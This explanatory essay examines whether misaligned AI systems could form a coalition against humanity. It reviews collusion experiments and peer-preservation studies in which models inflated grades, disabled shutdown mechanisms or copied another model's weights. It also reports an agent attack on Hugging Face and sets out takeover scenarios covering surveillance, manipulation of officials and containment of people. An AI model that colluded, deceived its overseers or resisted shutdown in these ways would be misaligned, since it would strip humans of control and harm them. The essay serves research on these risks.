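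Similar training could give AI systems similar aims, but that may not be enough to make them cooperate, since humans are also very similar to one another and often fail to cooperate. A thought experiment in the LessWrong discussion supposes that AI consists of billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, working on servers around the world, and that the copies come to think they should be in charge. The person who posed it doubts that they would decide anything collectively, because cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is not trivial. In this person's view, most would probably end up working with whichever group of humans created them or worked with them most closely.

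In the same discussion, Adele Lopez argues more generally that sufficiently intelligent systems will see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and will be clever enough to overcome the obstacles to it. This is persuasive for systems far more intelligent than any human, but much less so for systems of roughly human ability, which may not be clever enough.

The way companies use AI could also prevent systems from conspiring. A commenter on the *Common-Sense Case* describes a system that plans a hospital patient's next five minutes of care and milliseconds later assesses whether a building is stable, with no memory of the first task and nobody to conspire with. Some AI still works like this, but the objection has weakened now that agents work for days at a time and in large groups, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

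Aschenbrenner raises a case where the coalition argument is harder to make. The American and Chinese militaries will build AI systems to fight each other, and both will care a great deal about whether the systems actually fight. He argues that it would take an extreme failure for the systems to collaborate instead, and that a secret alliance would have to survive many opportunities for one member to expose the rest. Carlsmith replies that getting a misaligned system to fight in a way people would be happy with is close to the problem of aligning it. People who wanted their system to win would also be tempted to give it more resources and freedom. He agrees that systems exposing one another would help, but considers this a temporary fix, if it works at all.

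### Dividing the gains

AI systems that trust each other would still need to agree on who gets what. The *Common-Sense Case* suggests that they could build a successor whose goal is a weighted sum of their own goals, then hand it all their resources. After the handover, none of them would have to rely on the others' good behaviour, because the successor would pursue all of their goals.

The arithmetic is less simple than it sounds. Suppose the successor spends a share *x* of all resources on A's goal and the rest on B's, with weights *a* and *b*. If each goal benefits in proportion to what is spent on it, the successor maximises

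*a* × *x* + *b* × (1 − *x*).

Unless the weights are exactly equal, it spends everything on the goal with the higher weight. The result is different if extra resources matter less and less. For example, if the benefit grows with the square root of the resources, A's share is

*x* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²),

so weights of 2 and 1 give A four-fifths of the resources. To choose fair weights, the systems must know how much each of them values additional resources, and each may have an incentive to lie about it. They could instead agree on fixed shares, but someone would then have to enforce the agreement.

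A weighted sum also requires goals that can be written as mathematical functions. Current AI systems may have no such functions, in which case merging their goals might be no easier than merging two people's. However, systems that improve themselves may give themselves explicit goals, because these are harder for others to manipulate and less likely to drift. Systems without explicit goals could still negotiate over what a successor should value and build it together. The closest human equivalent is raising a child, which is slow, expensive and unreliable by comparison. If merging is easiest for systems with simple goals, they will have an advantage over systems with complicated goals, including any that share human values.

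Either way, the systems would have to give a successor the goals they intend, which is the alignment problem that humans had failed to solve. They would also have to stop one another from sabotaging the successor during construction. The post predicts that they would succeed, since humans sometimes manage comparable projects such as international treaties.

Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, is much less confident that AI systems can settle their differences. He argues that bargaining between several very powerful systems could fail catastrophically, that aligning each system would not reduce this risk enough, and that people cannot safely leave the problem to the systems.

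Intelligent parties can fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win a war. Say two systems are competing for resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. But if each thinks it has a 75% chance, each expects 65, and no split of 100 gives both that much. Better information would solve this problem, but a system may not want to reveal its strengths to a rival.

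An AI system that expects the coalition's members to fight each other after the takeover has less reason to join. It may still join if it expects humans to shut it down otherwise, just as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union fought Germany together before turning against each other. A later war between AI systems could also endanger humans, who might well be living where it was fought.

### Whether humans could outbid the coalition

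Humans can also make offers, but the *Common-Sense Case* argues that they would be outbid because they cannot take part in the negotiations. If people don't know how to specify their own values or recognise them in a machine, they cannot check whether a jointly built successor would respect their interests. One of the systems could teach them how, but the systems would then have to share the gains with another party.

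The post's more ordinary reason is that powerful parties talk to each other more often and understand each other better. In its main example, two industrial nations that hate each other want to colonise a small tribe's land, and a clever member of the tribe secretly offers to help one against the other. But the two nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe. The nation with the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in other talks. Its rival works out what is going on and makes a better offer, so the tribe loses even though the nations feel no loyalty to each other.

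A commenter objects that colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that native peoples did choose sides. In what is now the United States, the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and the commenter thinks their choice of allies was probably important. The author asks in reply how often colonised peoples ended up better off by choosing sides. Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico, is one of the better cases. It helped Hernán Cortés defeat the Aztecs and kept special privileges for centuries, but under Spanish rule.

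People may have some advantages in bidding for AI systems' support. They can make promises in contracts that courts will enforce, whereas AI systems planning to seize power would have to trust partners they know to be lawbreakers. Successful revolutionaries often turn on each other for this reason. A single government or company could also make an offer without the agreement of all humanity.

The difficulty is how much humans would have to offer. In the inequality above, an offer works by raising *w*, the value of serving humans. A system with modest goals might accept a small offer, but it had little reason to join a seizure of power anyway. A system with unbounded goals might want a large share of all future resources. Humans are unlikely to offer that, and doing so would mean giving up much of what they were trying to protect.

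### How humans could lose without a coalition

Humans could lose power even if AI systems never cooperate. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to their forests even though humans have always competed and fought with one another and no person or institution rules the world. The paper is concerned with whether humans are left out of power, by one AI system or by many.

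His replies to Aschenbrenner include a simple model of a world with rival AI rulers, in which several evenly matched systems each try to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. The balance of power works perfectly, but the systems still devote the future to generating clicks. Rivalry restrains China and Amazon in ways that benefit people because people, through their own states and companies, are among the rivals.

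Daniel Kokotajlo makes the same point with the Spanish conquest of the Americas, where the conquistadors fought each other while they conquered and colonised. In 1520, during the campaign against the Aztecs, Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. In Peru, the followers of Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro fought a civil war over Cuzco a few years after taking it from the Incas. The Spanish needed far less unity than one might expect, although they relied on many native allies.

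According to Carlsmith, humans would be in a precarious position if nearly all of the most capable AI systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and those systems drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. The systems could gain this control without conspiring. To show how, he imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees care about food and entertainment, but for the right reward they will design vaccines, win elections or make someone a billion dollars. Even people who know the risks will be tempted to use them, and those who refuse will lose to those who use them. The result would resemble the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

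Humans have advantages that chimpanzees lacked, because they design AI systems, can see them coming and write the laws those systems will first operate under. Carlsmith sees two ways for people to stay competitive. They could build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which would be a lasting solution, or they could rely on other strengths, such as control of computer chips, existing armies and less autonomous AI tools. He expects these other strengths to help only temporarily, at best, if AI systems keep improving.

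Still, the absence of a coalition would help humans. If AI develops fairly slowly and many systems have similar abilities, Carlsmith expects humans and misaligned systems to trade and bargain in complicated ways, rather than a single "AI bloc" to unite against humanity. He finds this comforting. Chimpanzees could never bargain with humans this way, because they had nothing to offer one human faction in return for help against another.

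### Which premises carry the argument

Widespread misalignment is the most important premise because both Carlsmith's argument and the argument for a coalition depend on it. If most powerful AI systems do what people want, a few hostile ones have too few allies and don't control the economy.

The case for a coalition depends on AI systems trusting each other and on humans being unable to offer them a better deal. Both assume that AI systems can make and keep agreements with one another more easily than with people. Otherwise, humans would be possible partners on the same footing as other AI systems. The assumption is plausible for systems so far beyond us that we could not understand a deal's terms or check whether anyone was keeping it. It is weak for systems of roughly human ability, which would have much the same trouble reading each other's intentions as we have reading theirs. The premise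 about gains is easy to accept for systems with very ambitious goals but hard to accept for others. Whether the AI systems would divide the gains peacefully matters least, because if they quarreled after a victory, they would already have taken power from humans.

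## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems acting together

AI agents already cooperate with one another, sometimes without permission, but cooperation alone does not show that they would side with each other against humans. An agent may cooperate because its task rewards cooperation, because it learned from human text that colleagues help each other, or out of solidarity, meaning that it treats AI systems as a group with common interests. Only solidarity would be direct evidence for a coalition against humans, although a coalition could also form without it if every member gained enough.

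### Whose collusion?

In economics and law, collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, as when firms agree to keep prices high. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the word more loosely for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This includes cooperation that the law may not forbid, that involves simple trading programs which may have no intentions, or that happens without any messages a person would recognise. It also includes unwanted cooperation between systems that have no rivalry to overcome because they already have the same goal.

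Whether cooperation is "unwanted", and so counts as collusion, depends on the observer's interests. Suppose one AI system monitors another, catches it breaking the rules and reports it to a human, who shuts it down. The human calls this oversight, but from the other system's point of view, the monitor and the human have colluded against it. If the monitor keeps quiet instead, the human would call that collusion. Labeling cooperation as collusion doesn't explain why the agents cooperated.

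The example matters because many proposals for keeping AI safe use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods may fail if the systems learn to collude without people noticing. In early 2025 they also found that most work on AI collusion was either speculative or limited to very simple settings.

### Cartels in simulated markets

In discussing collusion in markets, Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current agents.

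In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices for rival firms in each round of a simulated market. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open language model. The researchers told some agents to maximise profit over a long period ("patient" agents) and others to consider only present profit. They compared the resulting prices with the competitive price, at which no firm could earn more by changing its own price alone.

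| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The task's rewards explain most of this pattern. Agents kept prices high only when they had a reason to care about future profit. Solidarity among AI systems explains it poorly, because when Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with an older kind of trial-and-error learning program, the two never settled into lasting collusion. Models of different ability could still collude. A larger and a smaller version of the language model kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

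High prices are not always a sign of cooperation, either. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats. To test for punishment, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next moves with those in the original. Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

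Most of the other cartel-like results came from pricing rules that did not depend on market conditions. Qwen3-8B, for example, priced well above the monopoly level, but its prices fell to roughly that level, relative to costs, when the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten. A change of currency unit should not affect a seller that bases its prices on its rival's behavior.

What agents write about their plans can also mislead. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which pricing agents wrote about avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues concluded that fear of retaliation partly explained the high prices. Tran and Yu found that most agents that write about price wars never wage them. Keppo and colleagues' patient agents also wrote about price wars, but the researchers say their experiments do not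 identify why the agents collude.

Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that turn out well, and found that the results depended on the training partner. A model trained against copies of itself learned to charge a fixed markup and ignore its rival. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high, but never learned to punish price cuts. A model trained against a rival that habitually cheated learned to match the cheat's price cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each of the last two models with a copy of itself. Both pairs could earn the same cartel profits, but only the pair trained against the cheat could enforce the high prices, and only in four of nine training runs.

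### Deals that fall apart

When AI sellers collude, the collusion depends heavily on the particular agents involved. In a pilot experiment for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna set prices in five markets for 30 rounds and colluded in three. Each market then continued for ten more rounds in three versions. With the same two agents, prices stayed in the collusive range for all 30 extra rounds, ten from each colluding market. That fell to 9 of 30 rounds when a fresh agent replaced one of the pair, and to 1 of 30 when fresh agents replaced both.

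The arrangement depended on the two agents' shared history, and using the same model was not enough to restore it. Customers did not benefit when it broke down, because the new agents opened with prices above the monopoly price. In another pilot, five sellers could chat with one another while a chief executive pressed them for higher margins. They asked identical prices every hour, but trades were clearly above the competitive price of $90 in only one session.

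Newer models have also broken explicit deals. The testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year, and told each to make more money than the others. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law, but it later proposed similar schemes.

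These betrayals are some evidence against solidarity among AI systems, but the task encouraged them. Only one agent could finish first, so any agent that kept a promise that hurt its own chances helped a rival win. AI systems facing a common human opponent would have more reason to keep their promises.

Language models often look more cooperative than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner, but in only 28.5% when their partners changed. This makes sense, because a stranger you will not meet again cannot repay you. Most of the models barely reacted to the difference. Qwen cooperated in every round, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88% when partners changed, while Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

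A habit picked up in training seems to explain this better than a calculation of rewards does, but the habit is not universal. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the best-performing model adapted faster than people after an opponent changed strategy, but people kept up more long-term cooperation. That comparison had only ten human participants.

None of this shows whether a model cooperates more readily with a partner because the partner is an AI system. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) comes closer. It had models play a game in which players contribute points to a common pool, and told them either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. Contributions differed measurably between the two conditions, so what a model is told about its partner's identity can affect cooperation. A test of solidarity among AI systems would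 also need a condition with human partners.

### Favouring AI systems over people

Models sometimes favour AI work over human work. In Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between products, and between academic papers, using descriptions written by people or by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They mostly preferred the AI-written descriptions. Since those descriptions might have been better, the researchers counted this as bias only where models chose the AI version more often than human judges did.

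This could be a preference for AI systems or just for a style of writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) supports the second reading, since in the same data it finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. Either way, people who write for themselves may be at a disadvantage if models screen job applications or choose suppliers, even if no AI system is trying to help another.

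Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested group loyalty more directly in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are meaningless. They split 64 agents into two groups and had each agent divide points between two recipients, with more for one meaning less for the other. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of AI agents, but the favouritism disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was human.

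These agents discriminated against other AI agents but treated humans fairly, which is the opposite of what solidarity among AI systems would predict. Wang and colleagues attribute the favouritism to patterns in human social data, and the fairness to a separate norm about how to treat people. That norm is fragile, because the favouritism could return when the agents were unsure whether the others were human. An AI system that deals with people mostly through text will often be unsure whether they are human.

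### Protecting other models

The most striking evidence for solidarity comes from Potter and colleagues' *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), which tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown. All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so at least some of the time. In one scenario, a model graded a company's finances after a year of losses. The guidelines called for a C, which would get another AI agent shut down, and the researchers checked whether the model inflated the grade. In others, models could disable the shutdown mechanism or copy the other model's weights (the numbers that make it up) to a safe server.

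Rates of protection reached 99% in some cases. They were higher when the records described the other agent as a cooperative colleague, but models sometimes protected uncooperative agents too. Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that protection "was not mentioned in the prompt at all". The assigned task therefore does not explain the behaviour, but solidarity, human-like loyalty or a general reluctance to cause harm could.

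A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, distinguished between these explanations by changing who was at risk. It first repeated the original experiments on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, and mostly found the same trends. The researchers then replaced the AI colleague, in tests of four models, with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they protected the AI system, with no significant difference.

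This is the best available evidence against solidarity in current models, but it is not conclusive. Samples of this size could miss a modest preference for AI colleagues. Being fired is also a different harm from being shut down. If a model thinks losing a job is less serious, protecting the human and the AI equally might mean that it cares more about the human.

The behaviour is still a problem for human control, because an AI supervisor that deliberately shields other AI systems is unreliable, whether or not it would do the same for a person. In nearly every case where the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and then justified disobeying them.

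Outside such experiments, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated in an attack on Hugging Face during tests in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this behavior as misaligned with their assigned tasks. Agents trying to pass similar tests have an obvious reason to help one another, so the incident is much stronger evidence that they can act together without permission than that they feel loyalty to AI systems as such.

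### More capable systems

The trends are too inconsistent to extrapolate from small models to large ones. In the replication, Qwen3.5 models generally protected other agents less often as their size increased from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, though not at every step. More time to reason made Gemini 3 Flash protect other agents more often and GPT-5.2 less often.

Even a steady decline would be hard to interpret, because larger models may learn more from safety training or may be better at recognising a test. If they recognise the test, the results are weak evidence of what they do when they think the situation is real.

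Today's broken deals are also weak evidence that AI systems will never trust one another. Far more capable systems might be able to check and enforce promises in ways that current agents can't. No experiment here gave agents a realistic chance of taking power from humans, so none tested the choice that matters most to the argument for a coalition.

Training may matter more than ability. Tran and Yu's models learned to cooperate in whatever way their training partners rewarded, so systems that companies train in large teams may well become good at teamwork. It is less clear whether they would use that skill for purposes nobody trained them for. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into training, their models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those they had practised in. The models were very small, and larger ones may generalise further.

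## How a coalition of AI systems could govern and keep humans in check

AI systems have set prices and graded company accounts in experiments, but none has governed people, so accounts of how they might do it rely on invented scenarios and on the record of human governments that ruled without consent. The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the darker of its two endings, two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, race to build superintelligence. The systems they build are misaligned and make a deal with each other at humanity's expense.

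Any ruling coalition needs a way to make decisions and some assurance that its members will keep their promises. How hard these are to secure depends on who the members are.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a single model would find it easiest to govern together. In *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander relays Kokotajlo's picture of a future in which three to ten companies can train the largest models. If a model's deepest values come from its original training, and later adjustments for particular jobs don't change them, all the copies of one company's model would form a natural faction. Alexander compares this faction to a hive mind, which would have no need for democracy or any government that respects minorities.

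*AI 2027* describes a coalition made up of copies of one model, Agent-5. OpenBrain runs 400,000 of these copies, which share a memory bank and work almost as a single mind. They would hardly need to vote or rely on promises to each other, because any copy with the same information would make much the same choice. Individual copies may not mind being switched off. The copies of Agent-4, the model that designed Agent-5, don't care about their own survival, though together they try to preserve the collective.

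A hive would split if its members' goals diverged. Alexander notes that if copies are fine-tuned, or trained further, for different jobs, those that run missile defence might have different values from those that run factories or direct traffic. Separate memories might also divide them. In *Sticky Collusion*, the pricing agents all ran on one model, but their collusion mostly ended when a fresh agent replaced an old partner. Those agents were competing for profit, so the parallel is loose. Still, a coalition that relied on shared memory would be vulnerable to anyone who could cut off its members' access to it.

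### Models from rival companies or states

Models from rival companies or states would probably have different goals, so they would have to bargain. Alexander expects their deals to resemble treaties between countries more than a common legal system. The models could not give every AI system one vote, because a faction could make 100 million copies of itself before a close election. Influence would more likely depend on things that are harder to copy, such as computer chips, factories and weapons.

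AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes how two such systems might come to rely on each other. In this variant of the 2025 scenario, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which then offers an alliance to DeepCent's model. Each system would like to cooperate for as long as that benefits it and then take everything for itself. They agree to something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both models working side by side throughout DeepCent. Agent-4 contributes research ideas, while DeepCent's model contributes computers and its standing with the government. Neither system gains by cheating, because it can't seize power without the other.

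The merger is only as stable as that balance. Suppose a member's share of the gains is *k*, its chance of seizing everything alone is *q*, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should stay in the coalition only while

*q* < *k*.

In the scenario, the Chinese model gets two-thirds of what the pair win, because it has more computers and a stronger government behind it. Agent-4 gets one-third, so it would have reason to break away once its chance of winning alone passes one in three. AI systems might improve within weeks, so a division that matched their strength in spring could be out of date by autumn. The members would have to keep renegotiating or stop one another from improving. The second option would give them a reason to restrict AI research everywhere, including research by humans.

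Human rivals have sometimes ruled together without much trust. Britain and France jointly governed the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, from 1906 to 1980. Each kept its own police and courts. A joint court decided land claims, and the king of Spain appointed its first president. The islanders were citizens of neither country.

### A jointly designed successor

Rival AI systems might build a neutral authority instead of using an existing one. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems persuade their governments to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want both countries to flourish. It actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' own goals, like the successor that the *Common-Sense Case* suggests. Once it is in place, a single system rules, so nobody has to bargain.

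The riskiest time is the changeover, when either side might secretly keep its old systems running. In the scenario, the two sides therefore replace their systems gradually and inspect each other's work. A side that cheats when the work is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty, as well as everything the other side has. Hiding a data centre is also dangerous, because the cheat's own treaty-bound systems would search for it.

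The 2026 variant gives Consensus-1 a smaller role. The systems that designed it continue to exist, and it holds them to a division of outer space: half for the Chinese model, a quarter for Agent-4, and a quarter for Elara-3, an American model that serves the United States and its allies. Greenblatt would not call the result a takeover if humans kept a fifth of all power, and under this division they keep slightly more. Consensus-1 runs on chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. A reader commenting on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* expects Consensus-1 to enforce the shares with a robotic police force, much as a state enforces property rights.

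The treaty could collapse before the chips are ready, and the scenario leaves open whether collapse or success is more likely. Later, Consensus-1 might not have the goals its designers intended, since they are fairly sure of their work but not certain. Even if it did, it would face cases the treaty did not cover, and its designers might by then be too weak to overrule its interpretation. They would have put themselves under a ruler they could not check, which is what Sparrow warns humans against.

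Consensus-1 appears in both scenarios, but this is not independent support for the idea, because the 2026 variant's writer took it from the earlier scenario after two other endings ran into problems. The writer does not know whether reusing it reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the situation.

### Why AI systems would rule humans at all

A coalition might be able to rule humans but have no reason to. Bales says AI systems could want power over people because people can work and can get in the way. Both reasons are strongest for systems of middling ability, a range Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Weaker systems could not rule people, while much stronger ones could do the work better themselves and would have little to fear.

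Bales leaves open whether AI will ever be in this zone, able to overpower humanity but still dependent on it. If AI's abilities grow fairly smoothly, it should pass through the zone at some point. But any system that can overpower humanity may already be able to do without it, in which case the zone does not exist. Bales also mentions that a system could be strong in the abilities needed to seize power and weak in others. This seems the most realistic version, because AI abilities are so uneven. For example, a system might run a government's computers very well for years before any robot could reliably repair a power line in a storm.

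*AI 2027* includes a short period of this kind. In 2028, Agent-5 hires displaced workers at very high salaries to build factories and directs every detail through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By late 2029, only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. Human labour is therefore worth controlling for about two years, and the AI system pays for it during that time.

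Paying people may well work better than forcing them. Bales points out that people would probably retaliate against force, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, which could narrow the gap in ability. He does not settle whether conditions inside the Goldilocks zone favour force or trade. Trade would not necessarily leave people free. Critics accuse the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road programme of using economic ties to gain power over poorer countries, and AI systems could do the same.

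A coalition complicates the argument because its members may differ in ability, with some in the zone and others far above it. The strongest members might then decide what happens to humans, whatever the rest prefer, and the weaker ones might hire other AI systems for work they cannot do themselves.

The two reasons for ruling people would also probably disappear at different times. Human labour loses its value once machines do everything better, but the threat from humans may last longer, because even a weak group with enough chips might train a powerful new AI system. If keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies is enough to remove the threat, as Bales suggests, a coalition could ignore the rest of human life.

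Bales adds that rule by AI might be temporary. Once the systems no longer needed human labour or feared human resistance, they might leave people alone, particularly if their goals were narrow. This is less reassuring if their goals are broad, because systems that don't need people have one less reason to avoid harming them and may still want the land people live on.

### Restrictions and surveillance

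A ban on training advanced AI and making certain weapons would be the lightest form of control. The AI Futures Project's 2026 variant illustrates how such a ban might be enforced. Until enough treaty chips exist, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. They cut the fast cables between the remaining processors, so nobody can train new models on them, and post foreign inspectors in the data centres. AI services become scarce and the economy suffers badly. Within a year the data centres are running again and AI research resumes under a speed limit.

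In that story governments sign the treaty willingly, though only the highest levels of the US government know about the AI systems' private deal over space. Once the disruption ended, daily life under such a ban could be close to normal. Parents would send their children to school, firms would compete and parliaments would pass budgets. Most people would rarely notice the ban. But people would probably need AI of their own to take power back from AI systems, so the ban alone might make all their other losses permanent.

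Governing also requires checking that people obey. In the 2026 variant, intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing below 5% of the total, and the United States searches for hidden laboratories that could make biological weapons. The scenario describes the surveillance as stifling but bearable.

AI systems could monitor people much more thoroughly than a human police state could. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of 16 million, and still could not listen to everyone. A coalition of AI systems could do so without human staff who might take bribes or change sides. People could talk about football, and could complain about their rulers if the coalition considered complaints harmless, but they could not plan resistance anywhere a microphone or camera might pick it up.

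### Dependence and human allies

A coalition that ran the farms, power stations and armies might hardly need to forbid anything. The East India Company controlled Indian princes in a similar way from the late 18th century. Under a "subsidiary alliance", a prince gave up his independent foreign policy and paid for Company troops to protect him. He kept his title and much of his authority at home, but he could not easily fight the army that defended his territory.

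In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 warns American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons with AI, and the Chinese systems give Beijing the same warning about the United States. Out of fear of the other, each side gives AI control of more of its forces. The AI systems have already agreed to support one another against humans. A coalition could therefore benefit from keeping the humans it governs divided, even when its own members are at peace.

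For most people, dependence might feel like living in a generous welfare state. They would have food, medicine and an income without having to work, but no way to put pressure on whoever provided them. The reason, as Kokotajlo said in a September 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is that whoever controls all the AI systems no longer needs people. Kulveit and colleagues give much the same reason. A general strike, for example, would achieve nothing if machines did all the work.

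The coalition could also leave human officials in place and rule through them. Karnofsky imagines crude ways of doing this in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes, 2023). A new party that campaigns for AI rights takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AI systems have bribed or manipulated most of the party's members. Elsewhere, executives build more and more robot factories without understanding what they are for, and AI systems are rumoured to be paying or threatening them.

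Agent-5 works more subtly. Senior officials talk to it for hours every day because it gives the best advice they have ever had. It passes messages between senators, arranges favours, and acts nefariously only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. AI Futures Project thinks the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too strong, since ordinary lobbyists rarely capture an entire government, although they also face opponents of similar ability, while Agent-5 advises nearly everyone.

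Citizens might see no change under this kind of rule. They could vote out one minister and find that the next one followed the same advice. The risk for the coalition is that some officials would know enough to expose the arrangement, or to ask for more in return for their silence.

### Physical containment

Force is the most visible way to keep people in check. In Karnofsky's story, robots may seize a country's military equipment and start to enforce new laws. They could also confine people to certain areas. Canada did this to many First Nations people on the prairies from 1885 by requiring them to get a pass from a government official before leaving their reserves. Under a similar system, people might farm, raise families and elect local councils, but they would need permission to visit relatives outside their area.

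Containment takes many guards and invites revolt, so a coalition with other means available would probably use it only where it wanted the land or expected an uprising. Containment might hardly bother anyone if the area left to humans were large enough. In the 2026 variant, the division of space bars humans from three-quarters of the universe, but most people would never reach the boundary.

### Four pictures of AI rule

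Published scenarios combine these methods in different ways. They help in working out what AI rule could involve, but they are not evidence that it will happen. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. Four of the best-known scenarios also share contributors. Kokotajlo helped to write one, gave the interview behind another and advised Alexander on a third, so their agreement counts for less than it seems.

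Karnofsky's Cold Takes story describes what he expects by default if people pay little attention to the risks. AI systems gradually come to run companies and then whole countries, until they hold essentially all the power. They may kill people off, or everyone may live "under the direction and control of AIs with no way out". Karnofsky does not know what the systems would do with their power, but they might compete with one another for territory.

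Alexander's post for Astral Codex Ten builds on a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI improves quickly but without sudden jumps and people hand much of the economy to it. In one of the post's scenarios, the AI systems are slightly misaligned, but their values vary so much that they find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy. They become richer than humans and pursue their goals within the law. Alexander compares humans' position to that of Native Americans in the United States today, who are poor and have little political influence, but have some self-government and are protected by the same laws as everyone else. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

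In *AI 2027*, people are at their most comfortable in late 2029, under Consensus-1. Poverty has ended and most diseases have cures. Leaders and managers still appear to do their jobs, while everyone else can live on a luxurious basic income. Everybody knows that the AI systems could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with each week that passes without incident.

The fourth picture comes from Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects that, without international coordination, one to five companies will each have one to three top models and run a million copies of each. About ten minds would then decide almost everything. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, says they would control the robot armies, the information people see and the shape of civilisation. If nobody can choose the values of these minds, the result is rule by AI. If companies learn how to choose them, between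 one and 100 people would hold power, which would be a human dictatorship or oligarchy rather than an AI takeover. Kokotajlo would prefer to let everyone vote on the values.

| Scenario | Who rules | What people own | What people may decide | Whether it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's story | AI systems, perhaps as rivals | Not specified | Nothing that matters | No |
| Alexander's legal order | Many AI systems with different values | Property with legal protection, but little of the total wealth | Some of their own affairs | Unlikely, since the AI systems' lead keeps growing |
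| *AI 2027* in late 2029 | Consensus-1, through human officials | Great wealth, mostly from a basic income | Everything on paper, but only private matters in practice | No |
| Kokotajlo's ten minds | A few AI models, or the few people who choose their values | Whatever the rulers share | The AI systems' values, if people secure a vote on them early enough | Hard, since the rulers need nobody's cooperation |

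The table shows that comfort is a poor guide to security. People are richest under Consensus-1, which has complete power over them and exterminates them in 2030. They have the most rights in Alexander's legal order, where they are relatively poor. Someone living under Consensus-1 in 2029 would have had great difficulty telling it apart from a well-meaning ruler, because it deliberately waited to attack until it was almost sure to succeed.

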